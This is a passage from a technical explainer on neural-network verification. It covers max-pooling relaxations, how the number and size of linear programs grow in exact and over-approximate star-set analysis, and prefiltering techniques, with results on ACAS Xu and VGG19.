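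Rough bounds also affect the sloped line less than the flat constraint. If a quick estimate gave 8 as the upper bound of 4 + α, the flat constraint would become β ≤ 8, and the area of its relaxed region would rise from 7.5 to 15.5. The sloped line would have a slope of 5/6, and the area of its region would rise from 1.5 to only about 2.2. An analysis that solves fewer bounding programs therefore loses less precision with the sloped line.

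However, when the two highest upper bounds are equal, the slope is zero and the line is just the flat limit. For example, if two entries a and b vary independently between 0 and 1, the line gives β ≤ 1 even where both are 0. Ostrovsky and colleagues add further constraints for this situation, one of which becomes β ≤ a + b in this example. It forces β to 0 when both entries are 0 and reduces the volume of the relaxed region from 1/3 to 1/6. For two independent entries, the result is the smallest convex set that contains the true outputs. In a star, the entries may be linked through α, so a smaller set may exist.

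Max-pooling had no agreed standard relaxation when Ostrovsky and colleagues wrote their paper. They tested theirs on a toy network with two pooling windows, using a linear program to compute an upper bound on the output. Interval arithmetic and a linear program combining the best earlier constraints both gave a bound of 7, while their constraints gave 6.5. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter on larger networks too. In their best result against DeepPoly, they proved robustness to pixel changes 62% larger than DeepPoly could. DeepPoly is a verifier that uses the flat limit and needs no LP solver. Xiao and colleagues also chose a different lower bound, so the sloped line may not account for the whole gain.

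### Rewriting pooling as ReLUs

Instead of analysing pooling directly, one can replace it with ReLUs, using the identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), because the ReLU adds the difference when a is larger than b and adds zero otherwise. A 2 × 2 window, split into two pairs of entries, takes three ReLUs, two to find the larger entry in each pair and one to find the larger of those two. A window with k entries takes k − 1 ReLUs.

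In an ordinary chain of layers, b also has to pass through the ReLU unchanged, even if it is negative. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) does this by subtracting a lower bound l of b before the ReLU and adding it back afterwards, since b = ReLU(b − l) + l. The input to this extra ReLU is never negative, so it needs no case split or triangle relaxation. Any valid lower bound works, and l can be zero if the pooling layer follows a ReLU layer. A 2 × 2 pooling layer then becomes two rounds of affine and ReLU layers, with six ReLUs per window, of which at most three are unstable.

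After this rewriting, any ReLU verifier can analyse the network. The rewriting was necessary in the 2017 paper because Reluplex, an early verifier, did not support pooling. The rewritten network computes the same function, so exact analysis still gives the exact reachable set.

It can produce a tighter relaxation than the ImageStar method. The contested window in the example becomes 3 + ReLU(1 + α). The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 + 0.75α. Adding 3 gives 4.5 + 0.75α, the tightest possible linear upper bound.

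The rewriting loses precision when several entries vary. For the independent entries a and b between 0 and 1, the difference a − b ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle gives

β ≤ (a + b + 1)/2.

The relaxed region has volume 1/3, the same as with the flat limit and twice the best possible. At a = b = 1, the constraint allows β to reach 1.5, although neither entry can exceed 1. The error grows when the analysis combines two such pairs. If all four entries of a window vary independently between 0 and 1, each pair's maximum can reach 1.5 in the relaxation, and the final output can reach 2.25. The flat limit of direct pooling would keep the output at or below 1. An analyst can prevent the overshoot by adding a constraint after each ReLU that caps the result at the highest upper bound among the entries.

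In exact analysis, encoding max-pooling with ReLUs can cause unnecessary splits. If the first entry of a 2 × 2 window is the largest, the order of the third and fourth entries doesn't affect the output, but the ReLU that compares them may still split the set. Three unstable ReLUs can produce eight pieces, whereas direct pooling needs at most four. In over-approximate analysis, the triangle relaxations of the three ReLUs add three variables and nine constraints, while direct pooling adds one variable and five constraints.

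The number of linear programs depends on how the analysis finds its bounds. Exact bounds for the three ReLUs take six programs, the last two of which depend on the results of the first round, compared with at most four candidate tests. Ehlers built pooling directly into Planet to avoid simulating it with "a much larger number of ReLU nodes". When Planet has to branch on a pooling window, it considers each entry in turn as the largest.

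Bai and colleagues keep the rewriting but avoid the bounding programs. They compare the entries one at a time with the largest so far. If the next entry ranges from l to u, and the running maximum from L to U, they bound the difference by l − U and u − L. These subtractions take almost no computation, but they don't account for any dependence between the entries. For 3 + α followed by 4 + α, they give a range of −3 to 5, although the difference is always 1. The ReLU then looks unstable and is relaxed to a triangle unnecessarily.

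Even so, the method can be precise in practice. In one favourable setting, Bai and colleagues proved 98% of images robust, compared with 73% for DeepPoly and 76% for PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes several neurons together. Their method also bounds the rest of the network differently from these tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting. But it does show that a method that rewrites pooling as ReLUs and uses rough bounds for the differences can prove more images robust than tools that bound the maximum directly.

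## How the number and size of the programs grow with layers

The running time of an analysis depends on the number of sets it tracks, the number of linear programs it solves for each set, and the size of each program. All three can grow with depth. Over-approximate analysis tracks one set through the whole network and its programs get larger, while in exact analysis the programs stay small but the number of sets grows.

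The table gives the worst case for L ReLU layers of N neurons each, starting from a star with n variables and p constraints.

| | Over-approximate | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | 1 | up to 2^(LN) |
| Linear programs | at most 2LN | at most 2LN per final set |
| Variables in a program | up to n + (L − 1)N | n |
| Constraints in a program | up to p + 3(L − 1)N | fewer than p + LN |

### One set with growing programs

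Over-approximate analysis solves at most two programs per neuron, or 2LN in total, so doubling the number of layers doubles this maximum. The programs also grow, because every unstable neuron adds a variable and three constraints that stay in the star for the rest of the network. By layer k, a program can have n + (k − 1)N variables and p + 3(k − 1)N constraints.

The ACAS Xu networks show how quickly this happens. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, as *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes. If every neuron is unstable, the programs grow as follows:

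| Layer | Programs | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 160 |
| 3 | 100 | 105 | 310 |
| 4 | 100 | 155 | 460 |
| 5 | 100 | 205 | 610 |
| 6 | 100 | 255 | 760 |

There are at most 600 programs, or 500 if the input set is a box, because simple sums then give the first layer's bounds. The constraint matrix grows from 50 entries in the first layer to 193,800 in the last.

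To estimate the total time, suppose that a program with v variables takes a·v^q seconds, where a and q depend on the solver. (Constraints grow roughly in step with variables, so counting them as well would mainly change a.) Adding up the layers gives

T = 2aN × [n^q + (n + N)^q + … + (n + (L − 1)N)^q].

For a deep network with few inputs, this is close to

T ≈ 2a(LN)^(q+1)/(q + 1).

Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the time by about 2^(q+1) but only doubles the number of programs. The next table gives the exact sum for the six-layer example and for a network with twelve such layers.

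| q | Share of time in layer 6 of 6 | Time for 12 layers ÷ time for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 45% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 55% | 18.6 |

The value of q depends on the solver. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) cites an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as the power 2.38. With that algorithm, a network twice as deep would take about ten times as long to analyse. The simplex method has no such guarantee, but it works well in practice.

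The approximate formula depends on L and N only through their product, the total number of neurons, so widening the layers increases the running time about as much as adding layers. With q = 2, six layers of 100 neurons take 13% less time than twelve layers of 50. However, an analyst can solve all the programs of one layer in parallel, whereas the programs of the next layer require that layer's bounds.

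### Many sets with small programs

Exact analysis never adds a variable, so each linear program for an ACAS Xu network has five variables, whatever the layer. It has at most 309 constraints, ten from the input box and 299 from earlier splits. The analysis takes a long time because it has to solve separate programs to bound each set.

Bak and colleagues ran exact analyses of seven ACAS Xu problems without a prefilter and counted the linear programs. They also counted how many of these programs no prefilter could have avoided, because the neuron could take both signs.

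| Property | Network | Programs | Unavoidable by prefiltering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–6 | 91,762 | 1,886 |
| 3 | 2–7 | 77,896 | 1,626 |
| 3 | 3–5 | 80,988 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 5–2 | 54,758 | 3,779 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 53,036 | 1,926 |
| 4 | 2–7 | 38,748 | 753 |
| 4 | 5–9 | 68,750 | 1,591 |

Over-approximate analysis would need at most 600 programs for any of these networks. Exact analysis solved 65 to 153 times as many, and 93% to 98% of those only confirmed that a neuron was stable.

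Each program takes little time to solve. On 38,748 programs of a slightly simpler form, from property 4 on network 2–7, the commercial solver Gurobi averaged 0.17 milliseconds per call, or 6.6 seconds in total. Exact analysis handles that problem easily, but the harder ACAS Xu problem with 484,555 paths would require 291 million programs at 600 per path, which would take nearly 14 hours at the same speed. The true number of programs is lower because many paths share their early layers.

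Even 484,555 is tiny compared with 2³⁰⁰, partly because the input set has few variables. Suppose it has a single variable α. Each first-layer neuron then receives a linear function of α, which changes sign at most once, so N neurons cut the range of α into at most N + 1 pieces. With five variables, each neuron cuts the set along a flat boundary, and 50 boundaries can make at most 2,369,936 pieces (the sum of the binomial coefficients "50 choose i" for i from 0 to 5), compared with the general bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Later layers can cut every piece again, but the same limit applies inside each piece. With 50 or more input variables, one layer of 50 neurons can produce all 2⁵⁰ sets.

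Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, used exact analysis to check whether two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, behave alike. They passed each set through both networks, which increased the number of ReLUs that could split it. They identified the number of splits and the time spent on linear programs as the two bottlenecks. Their first version took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on nine problems, even though it used zonotopes to avoid some of the programs. Splitting can also lead to numerical errors in the solver, because two neurons that cut the set along nearly the same boundary leave a very thin piece between the cuts. They therefore rechecked each piece with exact fractions before discarding it as empty.

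In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), exact analysis of one ACAS Xu property ran out of time on three networks even with a 48-hour limit. Finding a violation can be much quicker than proving safety, since one unsafe input is enough. The method in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* explores one region of fixed ReLU signs at a time. For two properties, it identified the violating networks in the first region it examined, but it needed up to 10,000 regions to identify most of those that violate another.

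### Counting the programs for VGG19

Image classifiers have far more neurons. The 224 × 224 × 32 ImageStar in Tran and colleagues' estimate has 1,605,632 entries, which is why bounding them all takes 8.9 hours at 0.01 seconds per program. That is the cost of a single layer, and VGG19 has 18 ReLU layers:

| Part of VGG19 | ReLU layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (224 × 224 × 64) | 2 | 3,211,264 | 6,422,528 |
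| Block 2 (112 × 112 × 128) | 2 | 1,605,632 | 3,211,264 |
| Block 3 (56 × 56 × 256) | 4 | 802,816 | 3,211,264 |
| Block 4 (28 × 28 × 512) | 4 | 401,408 | 1,605,632 |
| Block 5 (14 × 14 × 512) | 4 | 100,352 | 401,408 |
| Fully connected | 2 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

The total is 14,860,288 neurons. Two bounds for each would take 29.7 million programs, or 83 hours at 0.01 seconds each.

The five max-pooling layers add to this, with a total of 1,530,368 windows of size 2 × 2. The bounds from the preceding ReLU layer already give the ranges of each window's entries, but each window may still need four candidate tests. These tests could add 6.1 million programs and 17 hours, which would bring the total to about 100 hours for one input set.

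This figure assumes that the programs never get slower. If only 1% of the neurons in the first ReLU layer were unstable, the star would gain about 32,000 variables and 96,000 constraints before reaching the second layer. The first four ReLU layers contain 65% of the neurons, so most of the programs are solved early, while the star is still relatively small. The last layers need few programs, but those are the largest.

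### Why the actual run took minutes

Tran and colleagues analysed VGG19 in 72 seconds with the over-approximate method and 234 seconds with the exact one. They attributed the large share of time spent in the ReLU and max-pooling layers to the linear programs. At 0.01 seconds per program, 72 seconds is enough for only 7,200 programs, about 0.02% of the 29.7 million, so the analysis must have skipped nearly all of them.

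It could do so because the input set was extremely small. Tran and colleagues took a photograph of a bell pepper and used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that fools the classifier. Subtracting the original photograph from the attacked one gives a difference image. The input set was

original + (0.5 + δ) × difference, with 0 ≤ δ ≤ 10⁻⁷.

This is a star with one generator, the difference image, and one predicate variable, δ. It is a very short line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each number in a 224 × 224 colour image. If every number could change independently, the star would need 150,528 predicate variables.

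Because δ has such a narrow range, most neurons keep the same sign over the whole set. Quick estimates from the range of δ can establish this without a solver. These estimates are exact when there is a single variable, because each pixel reaches its minimum and maximum at the two ends of the range. They become loose only after the analysis has relaxed a neuron or window and added another variable.

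The same runs show that analysis with a few more sets can be faster if its programs are smaller. On VGG19 at 80% of the attack, with δ up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, exact analysis took 175 seconds and over-approximate analysis took 201. With one input variable, every program in exact analysis also has one variable, whereas over-approximate analysis keeps a single star but adds many variables to it.

### Solving every program

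Salman and colleagues solved linear programs to find the bounds of every hidden neuron, then solved one more program for each wrong label. Their study therefore took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

They explain the need for the cluster with an example. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per image, so ten images need roughly 100,000. At 10 seconds each, these take a million seconds, or more than 11 days, on one processor. This estimate assumes one program per neuron, and solving for both the lower and upper bounds would double the time.

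The full study involved about 100 million jobs, averaging roughly 7 seconds each. The number is large partly because the study searched for the largest provably harmless pixel change. Each step of the search tries a different size of change, which alters the input set, so the analysis must recompute every bound. Even with 1,000 machines, Salman and colleagues ran this search on only ten images from each dataset.

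The programs become slower to solve as well as more numerous. Salman and colleagues found that the average solving time rose as networks became wider or deeper, and from layer to layer within a network. They attribute the effect of width and depth to the growing number of variables and constraints.

The linear programs in this comparison did not take advantage of stable neurons, which may explain why each one took longer to solve for networks trained to resist attacks than for ordinary networks. Mixed-integer programming adds variables that must be whole numbers, and it can describe a ReLU exactly by using a variable that is 0 or 1 to record the sign of its input. The mixed-integer verifier left out these variables for stable neurons and, by contrast, was faster on the robustly trained networks.

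Running many programs at once on separate processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. It also doesn't suit the hardware that neural networks usually run on. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that linear programs greatly limit verifiers that split the problem and solve a program for each piece, because the programs take a lot of computation and are hard to run in parallel on GPUs.

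### Input size, unstable neurons and memory

The number of layers alone is a poor guide to running time. Tran and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, then analysed an attack that darkens the brightest pixels. Each attacked pixel can take any value from 0 to δ times its original value, so tripling δ triples the range. The table gives the over-approximate method's running times in seconds for the two larger networks.

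| Network | Average pixels attacked | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 15 | 52 | 257 | 749 |
| Medium | 25 | 103 | 705 | 2,462 |
| Large | 15 | 67 | 232 | 489 |
| Large | 25 | 123 | 477 | 1,523 |

Tripling the range made the analysis 7 to 24 times slower, although neither the networks nor the number of input variables changed. The large network took longer than the medium one on the smallest input sets, but less time on all the others. For VGG19 at 50% of the attack, doubling the range of δ increased the over-approximate time from 72 to 197 seconds and the exact time from 234 to 1,770 seconds. Tran and colleagues conclude that input size affects performance more than any other factor, and that all methods scale to large networks only when the input set is small.

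A larger input set widens the range of each neuron, so more neurons become unstable. In the formula for T, only unstable neurons make the programs larger. If a prefilter also settles every stable neuron, only unstable neurons need programs, and the time for U unstable neurons is about

T ≈ 2aU^(q+1)/(q + 1).

With q = 2, analyzing a network would take about a thousandth as long if 10% of its neurons were unstable as it would if all of them were. The total number of neurons matters much less, although the prefilter still has to run on each one.

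A network with few inputs can still have many unstable neurons. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports tests on LinearizeNN, a benchmark with only four inputs but up to 500 unstable ReLUs. PyRAT, a verification tool, has a set type that leads to mixed-integer programs. This set type proved barely more properties than one with ordinary linear constraints, and it did worse on ACAS Xu. As the number of unstable ReLUs grew, the mixed-integer programs became too large to solve within the time limits of 60 seconds for LinearizeNN and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu.

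Each unstable neuron also increases memory use, because it adds a generator to the ImageStar and every generator is a full-size image. In the first block of VGG19, an image has 3,211,264 entries and takes 25.7 MB in double precision. Tran and colleagues calculate that 100 unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer would produce a star of about 2.4 GB. Their computer's 62.8 GB of memory could hold roughly 2,500 generators of this size, so it would run out if even one in a thousand of the layer's neurons were unstable.

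Exact analysis adds no generators, but each of its sets stores a centre and one generator per input variable. If the input has one variable and the first layer causes 100 splits, the 101 resulting sets need 202 images, about twice as many as the single over-approximate star. With 100 input variables, the exact sets would need 10,201 images, or 262 GB, while the over-approximate star would need 201 images, or about 5 GB.

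The constraints also take up memory. The triangles for U unstable neurons add 3U rows and U columns to the constraint matrix, so its size grows with the square of U. For 10,000 unstable neurons, a matrix that stores every entry, including zeros, takes 2.4 GB.

Many of the stored numbers are zeros, at least in the early layers. A new generator starts with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, and a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 filters spreads the 1 to at most 576 of the 3.2 million entries. Storing only the non-zero entries would save most of the memory at this stage. The saving shrinks with depth, because each further convolution spreads the generator over more of the image, and a fully connected layer can make every entry non-zero.

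## Settling neurons without a linear program and without losing precision

In the seven exact ACAS Xu runs above, more than nine in ten linear programs only confirmed that a neuron was stable. A prefilter can often prove the same thing with a few sums. If it succeeds, the analysis skips the neuron's linear programs. Otherwise it solves them as before. The reachable set is the same either way, so even a crude filter that wastes time doesn't reduce precision.

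So even a zonotope, which is often too loose to prove a safe network safe, can be a good filter. It only has to establish the signs of individual neurons, and many neurons have values far from zero.

### Range estimates from the predicate variables

The cheapest filter uses only the range of each predicate variable. If αⱼ lies between aⱼ and bⱼ, neuron i lies between

cᵢ + Σⱼ min(Vᵢⱼaⱼ, Vᵢⱼbⱼ) and cᵢ + Σⱼ max(Vᵢⱼaⱼ, Vᵢⱼbⱼ).

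This is the box sum from the first worked example, with general ranges in place of −1 to 1. As in that example, ignoring the constraints Cα ≤ d keeps the estimate sound but can make it too wide. The estimate settles the neuron unless it crosses zero.

In exact analysis, the predicate variables are those of the input set, and their ranges are usually known from the start. In over-approximate analysis, each unstable neuron adds a variable β that ranges from 0 to u, so its range needs no further computation. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) added this estimate to the original star algorithms to reduce the number of linear programs.

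A still simpler filter, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and computes the next layer's bounds from them. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses it before solving a semidefinite program, a more general optimisation problem than a linear program. The paper's method removes from the weight matrices any neurons that are never positive and models only the unstable ones, which makes the semidefinite program smaller.

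### An outer zonotope

The range estimate treats β as if it were independent of the other variables. A zonotope keeps part of the dependence, so it can settle more neurons.

Take the earlier pixel −1 + α, with α between −2 and 2, and suppose another neuron in the same layer has the value 2 + α. The second neuron is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The pixel is unstable, and the star represents its output by β, which lies between 0 and 1. Now let a neuron in the next layer compute four times the first output minus the second:

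4β − α − 2.

The range estimate for this neuron runs from −4 to 4. A zonotope instead encloses the pixel's ReLU in a parallelogram, which gives the first output the form 0.125 + 0.25α + 0.375γ, with γ between −1 and 1. Substituting this for β gives

0.5 + α + 1.5γ − α − 2 = −1.5 + 1.5γ.

The two α terms cancel, and the range is −3 to 0. The neuron is never positive, so its ReLU outputs zero and the analysis needs no linear program.

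The zonotope is sometimes looser than the range estimate. For a neuron that adds 0.5 to the pixel's output, the range estimate is 0.5 to 1.5, which settles the neuron, but the zonotope gives −0.25 to 1.5. Both ranges are sound, so an analysis can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

The outer zonotope is sound if it contains the star at every step. It starts as a box containing the input set, and each affine layer applies the same map to both sets. At an unstable neuron, the zonotope's parallelogram contains the star's triangle. Teuber and colleagues construct the parallelogram using bounds from linear programs where earlier splits have made the zonotope's own bounds loose.

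Exact analysis has to cut the star in two, but half a zonotope is generally not a zonotope, so Bak and colleagues leave the zonotope uncut. This is sound but makes the filter less precise. The star and the zonotope then have the same centre and generators, so the software can store them once, and the zonotope's bounds are the same as the range estimate. If the input set is a box, the star equals the zonotope until the first cut, so until then the sums give exact bounds and can prove that a neuron is unstable as well as stable.

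An analysis can supplement the zonotope with other bounds that are quick to compute. The tool nnenum, which grew out of Bak and colleagues' work, now also uses bound propagation, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

### A stored point

Once the star has been cut, the zonotope can prove that a neuron is stable, but not that it is unstable. To help prove instability, Bak and colleagues keep one point of the star and pass it through the network together with the set. If the point gives a neuron a positive value, the neuron's upper bound must be positive too, so the analysis solves only one linear program, for the lower bound. If that bound is zero or more, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is negative, the neuron is unstable. If the point gives the neuron a negative value, the analysis solves for the upper bound instead.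 It needs both programs only if the value is exactly zero.

When the star splits, one piece contains the stored point. The solver has already found a point with the opposite sign, which becomes the stored point for the other piece without extra computation.

In the earlier two-neuron layer, z₁ = −2 + 2α₁ + 2α₂ and z₂ = −5 + 4α₁ + 2α₂. The star is still a box at the first split, so the sums give the exact range of z₁, −6 to 2, without a linear program. The piece with z₁ ≤ 0 keeps the centre α = (0, 0) as its stored point. The other piece stores (1, 1), where z₁ reaches its maximum of 2.

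| Piece | z₂ at the stored point | Program to solve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | −5 | maximise z₂ | −1, so z₂ is stable |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1 | minimise z₂ | −3, so z₂ is unstable |

This takes two linear programs instead of four. A small rounding error in the stored point might cause an unnecessary split, but it can't make the analysis miss a necessary one, because the solver still has to confirm that a neuron is stable.

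The savings from the zonotope and the stored point multiply. Bounding a layer of 1,000 neurons takes 2,000 linear programs without a filter. If the zonotope settles 900 neurons, the other 100 need 200 programs, and the stored point reduces this to 100.

In over-approximate analysis, the stored point saves fewer linear programs because the triangle for an unstable neuron requires both l and u. The point saves a program only for neurons that turn out to be stable. If 40 of the remaining 100 neurons are stable, the analysis needs 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 programs. But stored points are easy to obtain in this mode. The triangle always contains the ReLU's true output, so running any permitted input through the network gives a point of the star in every layer.

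Exact analysis could recognise an unstable neuron without solving a linear program if it had stored two points that give the neuron inputs of opposite sign. Bak and colleagues suggest this as future work in their hexatope study, to avoid the linear programs that even a perfect prefilter would leave.

The same tests work for max pooling. To compare two entries of a window, the analysis can bound their difference, using cⱼ − cᵢ as the centre and Vⱼ − Vᵢ as the generator entries. For example, 4 + α always exceeds 3 + α by 1, even though their ranges overlap. Stored points also help, because the largest entry at a stored point must be a max-point candidate. In the earlier window with entries 4 + α and 3, the first entry is largest at α = 0, so only the second still needs a feasibility test.

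### Bounding a whole layer before splitting

A neuron that is stable on a set is also stable on every subset, so exact analysis can avoid repeated work by bounding all the neurons of a layer before it splits on any of them. Suppose the last neuron in a layer is stable, and ten earlier neurons split the set. Bounding the last neuron before the first split gives a result that holds for every piece, while waiting until the analysis reaches that neuron can mean bounding it in as many as 1,024 pieces.

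Bounding the layer first takes more work for unstable neurons, because the analysis bounds each one in the original set and again in both pieces after a split, which may have settled it. Bak and colleagues recompute bounds only for later neurons still unsettled, whereas the original star algorithm recomputed none.

Inherited bounds also help methods that don't use stars. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut the input set where a chosen neuron may change sign, then rotate the coordinates so that the cut becomes one side of a new box. In their example, the inputs x and y range from 0 to 1, one neuron receives x, and another receives y − x. After a cut at y = x, the rotated box around the piece with y ≥ x includes points where x is as low as −0.5. Bounds computed from this box alone would classify the first neuron as unstable, but the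 bounds from before the cut show that its input is never negative.

Hjort and Rezine use linear programs only to check that a cut is possible and to find the new box. These programs are small because they contain the input variables and the cuts but none of the network's neurons. On ACAS Xu, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, a verifier that halves the range of one input at a time.

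Separate verification problems can share stable neurons too, if one input set contains the others. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies methods that analyse a large set, called a template, and reuse the result for smaller sets inside it. A template has to be large to cover many problems, but a large template tends to have many unstable neurons, which are likely to make its analysis too imprecise to prove the property.

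### Shrinking the zonotope after a split

If splits never tighten the zonotope, it eventually becomes much larger than the star inside it. Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the box that limits its variables. The result is still a box, so the bounds are still simple sums.

One way to do this uses no linear program. Suppose the split adds the constraint f·α ≤ g, and each αⱼ currently lies between aⱼ and bⱼ. Let m be the smallest value of f·α over the box, which is again a simple sum. If m > g, the piece is empty and the analysis can discard it. Otherwise, the new limits are

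- αⱼ ≤ aⱼ + (g − m)/fⱼ, if fⱼ is positive
- αⱼ ≥ bⱼ + (g − m)/fⱼ, if fⱼ is negative

The analysis keeps a new limit on αⱼ only if it is tighter than the old one. The rule is sound because it sets every other variable to the value that allows αⱼ the widest range under the constraint.

In the piece with z₁ ≥ 0, the constraint is −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1. Over the box from −1 to 1, m is −2, so g − m is 1, and both variables must be at least 1 − 1 = 0. The estimated range of z₂ shrinks from [−11, 1] to [−5, 1], while the true range is [−3, 1]. In the other piece, the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 does not shrink the box.

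The rule uses one constraint at a time, so it can miss bounds that follow only from several constraints together. For example, α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5 and −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5 each leave the box from −1 to 1 unchanged, but adding them gives α₂ ≤ 0.5. Linear programs find every such bound by minimising and maximising each variable over the star, which takes two programs per variable after each split.

Bak and colleagues reduce this cost by storing, for each side of the box, a point where the star touches it. If that point is still in the star after a split, that side of the box stays where it is, and the analysis doesn't need to solve a linear program for it. They also tested hexatopes and octatopes, which allow some constraints on pairs of variables and so fit the star more closely than a zonotope. The table gives their counts for property 3 on network 1–6.

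| Filter | Programs to bound neurons | Programs to shrink the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, ignoring splits | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, shrunk after splits | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

Across the seven problems, the plain zonotope removed between 72% and 90% of the bounding programs. Shrinking it with linear programs removed more, but the shrinking used more programs than it saved, so the total number of programs was higher than for the plain zonotope in every case. The octatope left the fewest neurons unsettled but required more programs in total than using no filter.

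### Results on ACAS Xu

Bak and colleagues added the optimisations one at a time and ran each version on the 180 ACAS Xu problems (four properties on 45 networks) they had used to compare Copy and Bounds, again with a ten-minute limit. The table shows how many problems each version finished and its running time in seconds on two of them. A dash means the version ran out of time.

| Version | Finished | Property 3, network 1–4 | Property 1, network 1–1 |
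|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 77 | – |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 73 | – |
| Two bounds per neuron instead of two copies | 131 | 40 | 399 |
| Two bounds, with zonotope | 131 | 8 | 359 |
| Stored point, no zonotope | 147 | 19 | 166 |
| Stored point and zonotope | 147 | 6 | 159 |
| Both, with layer-wide bounds | 152 | 5 | 129 |
| All of these, shrinking with linear programs | 157 | 7 | 65 |
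| All of these, shrinking without linear programs | 166 | 5 | 50 |
| The previous version on 12 threads | 180 | 2 | 10 |

The early gain from depth-first search comes from the search order, not from filtering. Depth-first search follows one piece to the end of the network before starting another, so it can find an unsafe output early and stop. On safe networks, the two search orders take about the same time.

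The zonotope was most useful on problems that were already fairly quick. It made property 3 on network 1–4 five times faster when the analysis computed two bounds per neuron, but it saved only 10% on property 1. It didn't increase the number of problems finished within the limit, with or without the stored point. It also added time on a few slow problems. Property 1 on network 4–4, for example, took 523 seconds with the stored point alone and 584 seconds with both.

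The stored point helped on both quick and slow problems, because it can avoid a linear program however loose the zonotope is. Shrinking the box mattered most on the slow problems, where the stars had been split many times. Shrinking without linear programs worked better overall than shrinking with them, although it gives a looser box. On property 3 with network 1–1, shrinking with linear programs increased the running time from 58 to 103 seconds, while shrinking without them left it at 58.

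Bak and colleagues expect shrinking to take longer on problems with more than five inputs, especially when it uses linear programs, because each extra input adds two more to solve.

On a separate problem, property 9 on network 3–3, the fully optimised version took 88 seconds and NNV's exact method took 12,576, although both explored the same 338,600 paths. The filters account for only part of this 143-fold difference, because the optimised version also ran on 12 threads, which made the long runs in the table almost five times faster, and the two tools differ in language and implementation. With the optimisations, exact analysis was faster than Neurify and ERAN, two verifiers that start from an over-approximation and refine it, which took 393 and 318 seconds. Judged by NNV's time, exact analysis would have seemed much slower than both.

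The filters reduce the work on each path but don't remove any paths. Under property 1, a network is unsafe if one of its outputs exceeds 1,500, and on network 1–1 that output never reaches 1. Neurify proved the network safe from a rough over-approximation in 0.1 seconds. The optimised exact method took 10 seconds because it still had to follow every path.

NNV later added its own zonotope prefilter and ran 20 to 1,400 times faster than Reluplex. NNV was already much faster than Reluplex without the filter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. On property 3, Tran and colleagues had measured speedups over Reluplex of about 21 times for exact stars and 547 times for over-approximate stars, using only range estimates.

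Bak's 2021 paper *nnenum* reports that the tool outperformed all others on ACAS Xu, sometimes by orders of magnitude, in the 2020 competition for neural network verifiers, the first international one. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, a talk on the same work, lists six entrants and 186 problems. By the time of the competition, nnenum also combined splitting with over-approximation, so its lead doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

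### When the filters stop working

A wider input set makes more neurons unstable, and it can also stop a filter from settling neurons that are still stable. Suppose a neuron has the value −2 at the centre of the set and can move by 1 in either direction. Its range is −3 to −1, which is entirely negative, so the filter settles it. If every input range becomes three times as wide, the neuron can move by 3, and its range of −5 to 1 crosses zero. Any constraints on the star might still keep the neuron negative, but the sums don't include them.

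In exact analysis, depth makes this worse, because the stars keep shrinking while an uncut zonotope doesn't. The property 9 run splits the input box into 338,600 pieces, so the average piece has 1/338,600 of the box's volume. With five inputs, a box of that volume and the same proportions would be about 8% as wide in each direction. A zonotope that ignored every split would still compute each neuron's range over the full box, which is about 13 times too wide. Shrinking the box helps, but it can only shrink to the smallest box around the piece, which is as large as the original if the piece is a thin sliver running diagonally from corner to corner.

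In over-approximate analysis, the looseness of each parallelogram carries over into the next layer, where more neurons look unstable and need parallelograms too. Teuber and colleagues measured the share of neurons in each layer whose range contained zero, on an ACAS Xu network and the network they compared it with. The over-approximating zonotope produced many more such neurons than exact analysis. The researchers call the false ones "ghost splits" and note that only the first neuron the analysis finds unstable is certain to be so.

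If the zonotope settles none of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, exact analysis with a stored point still needs about 1,000 linear programs for every set that reaches the layer. Over-approximate analysis needs 2,000 if all the neurons are unstable, because the stored point doesn't eliminate any of them in that case.

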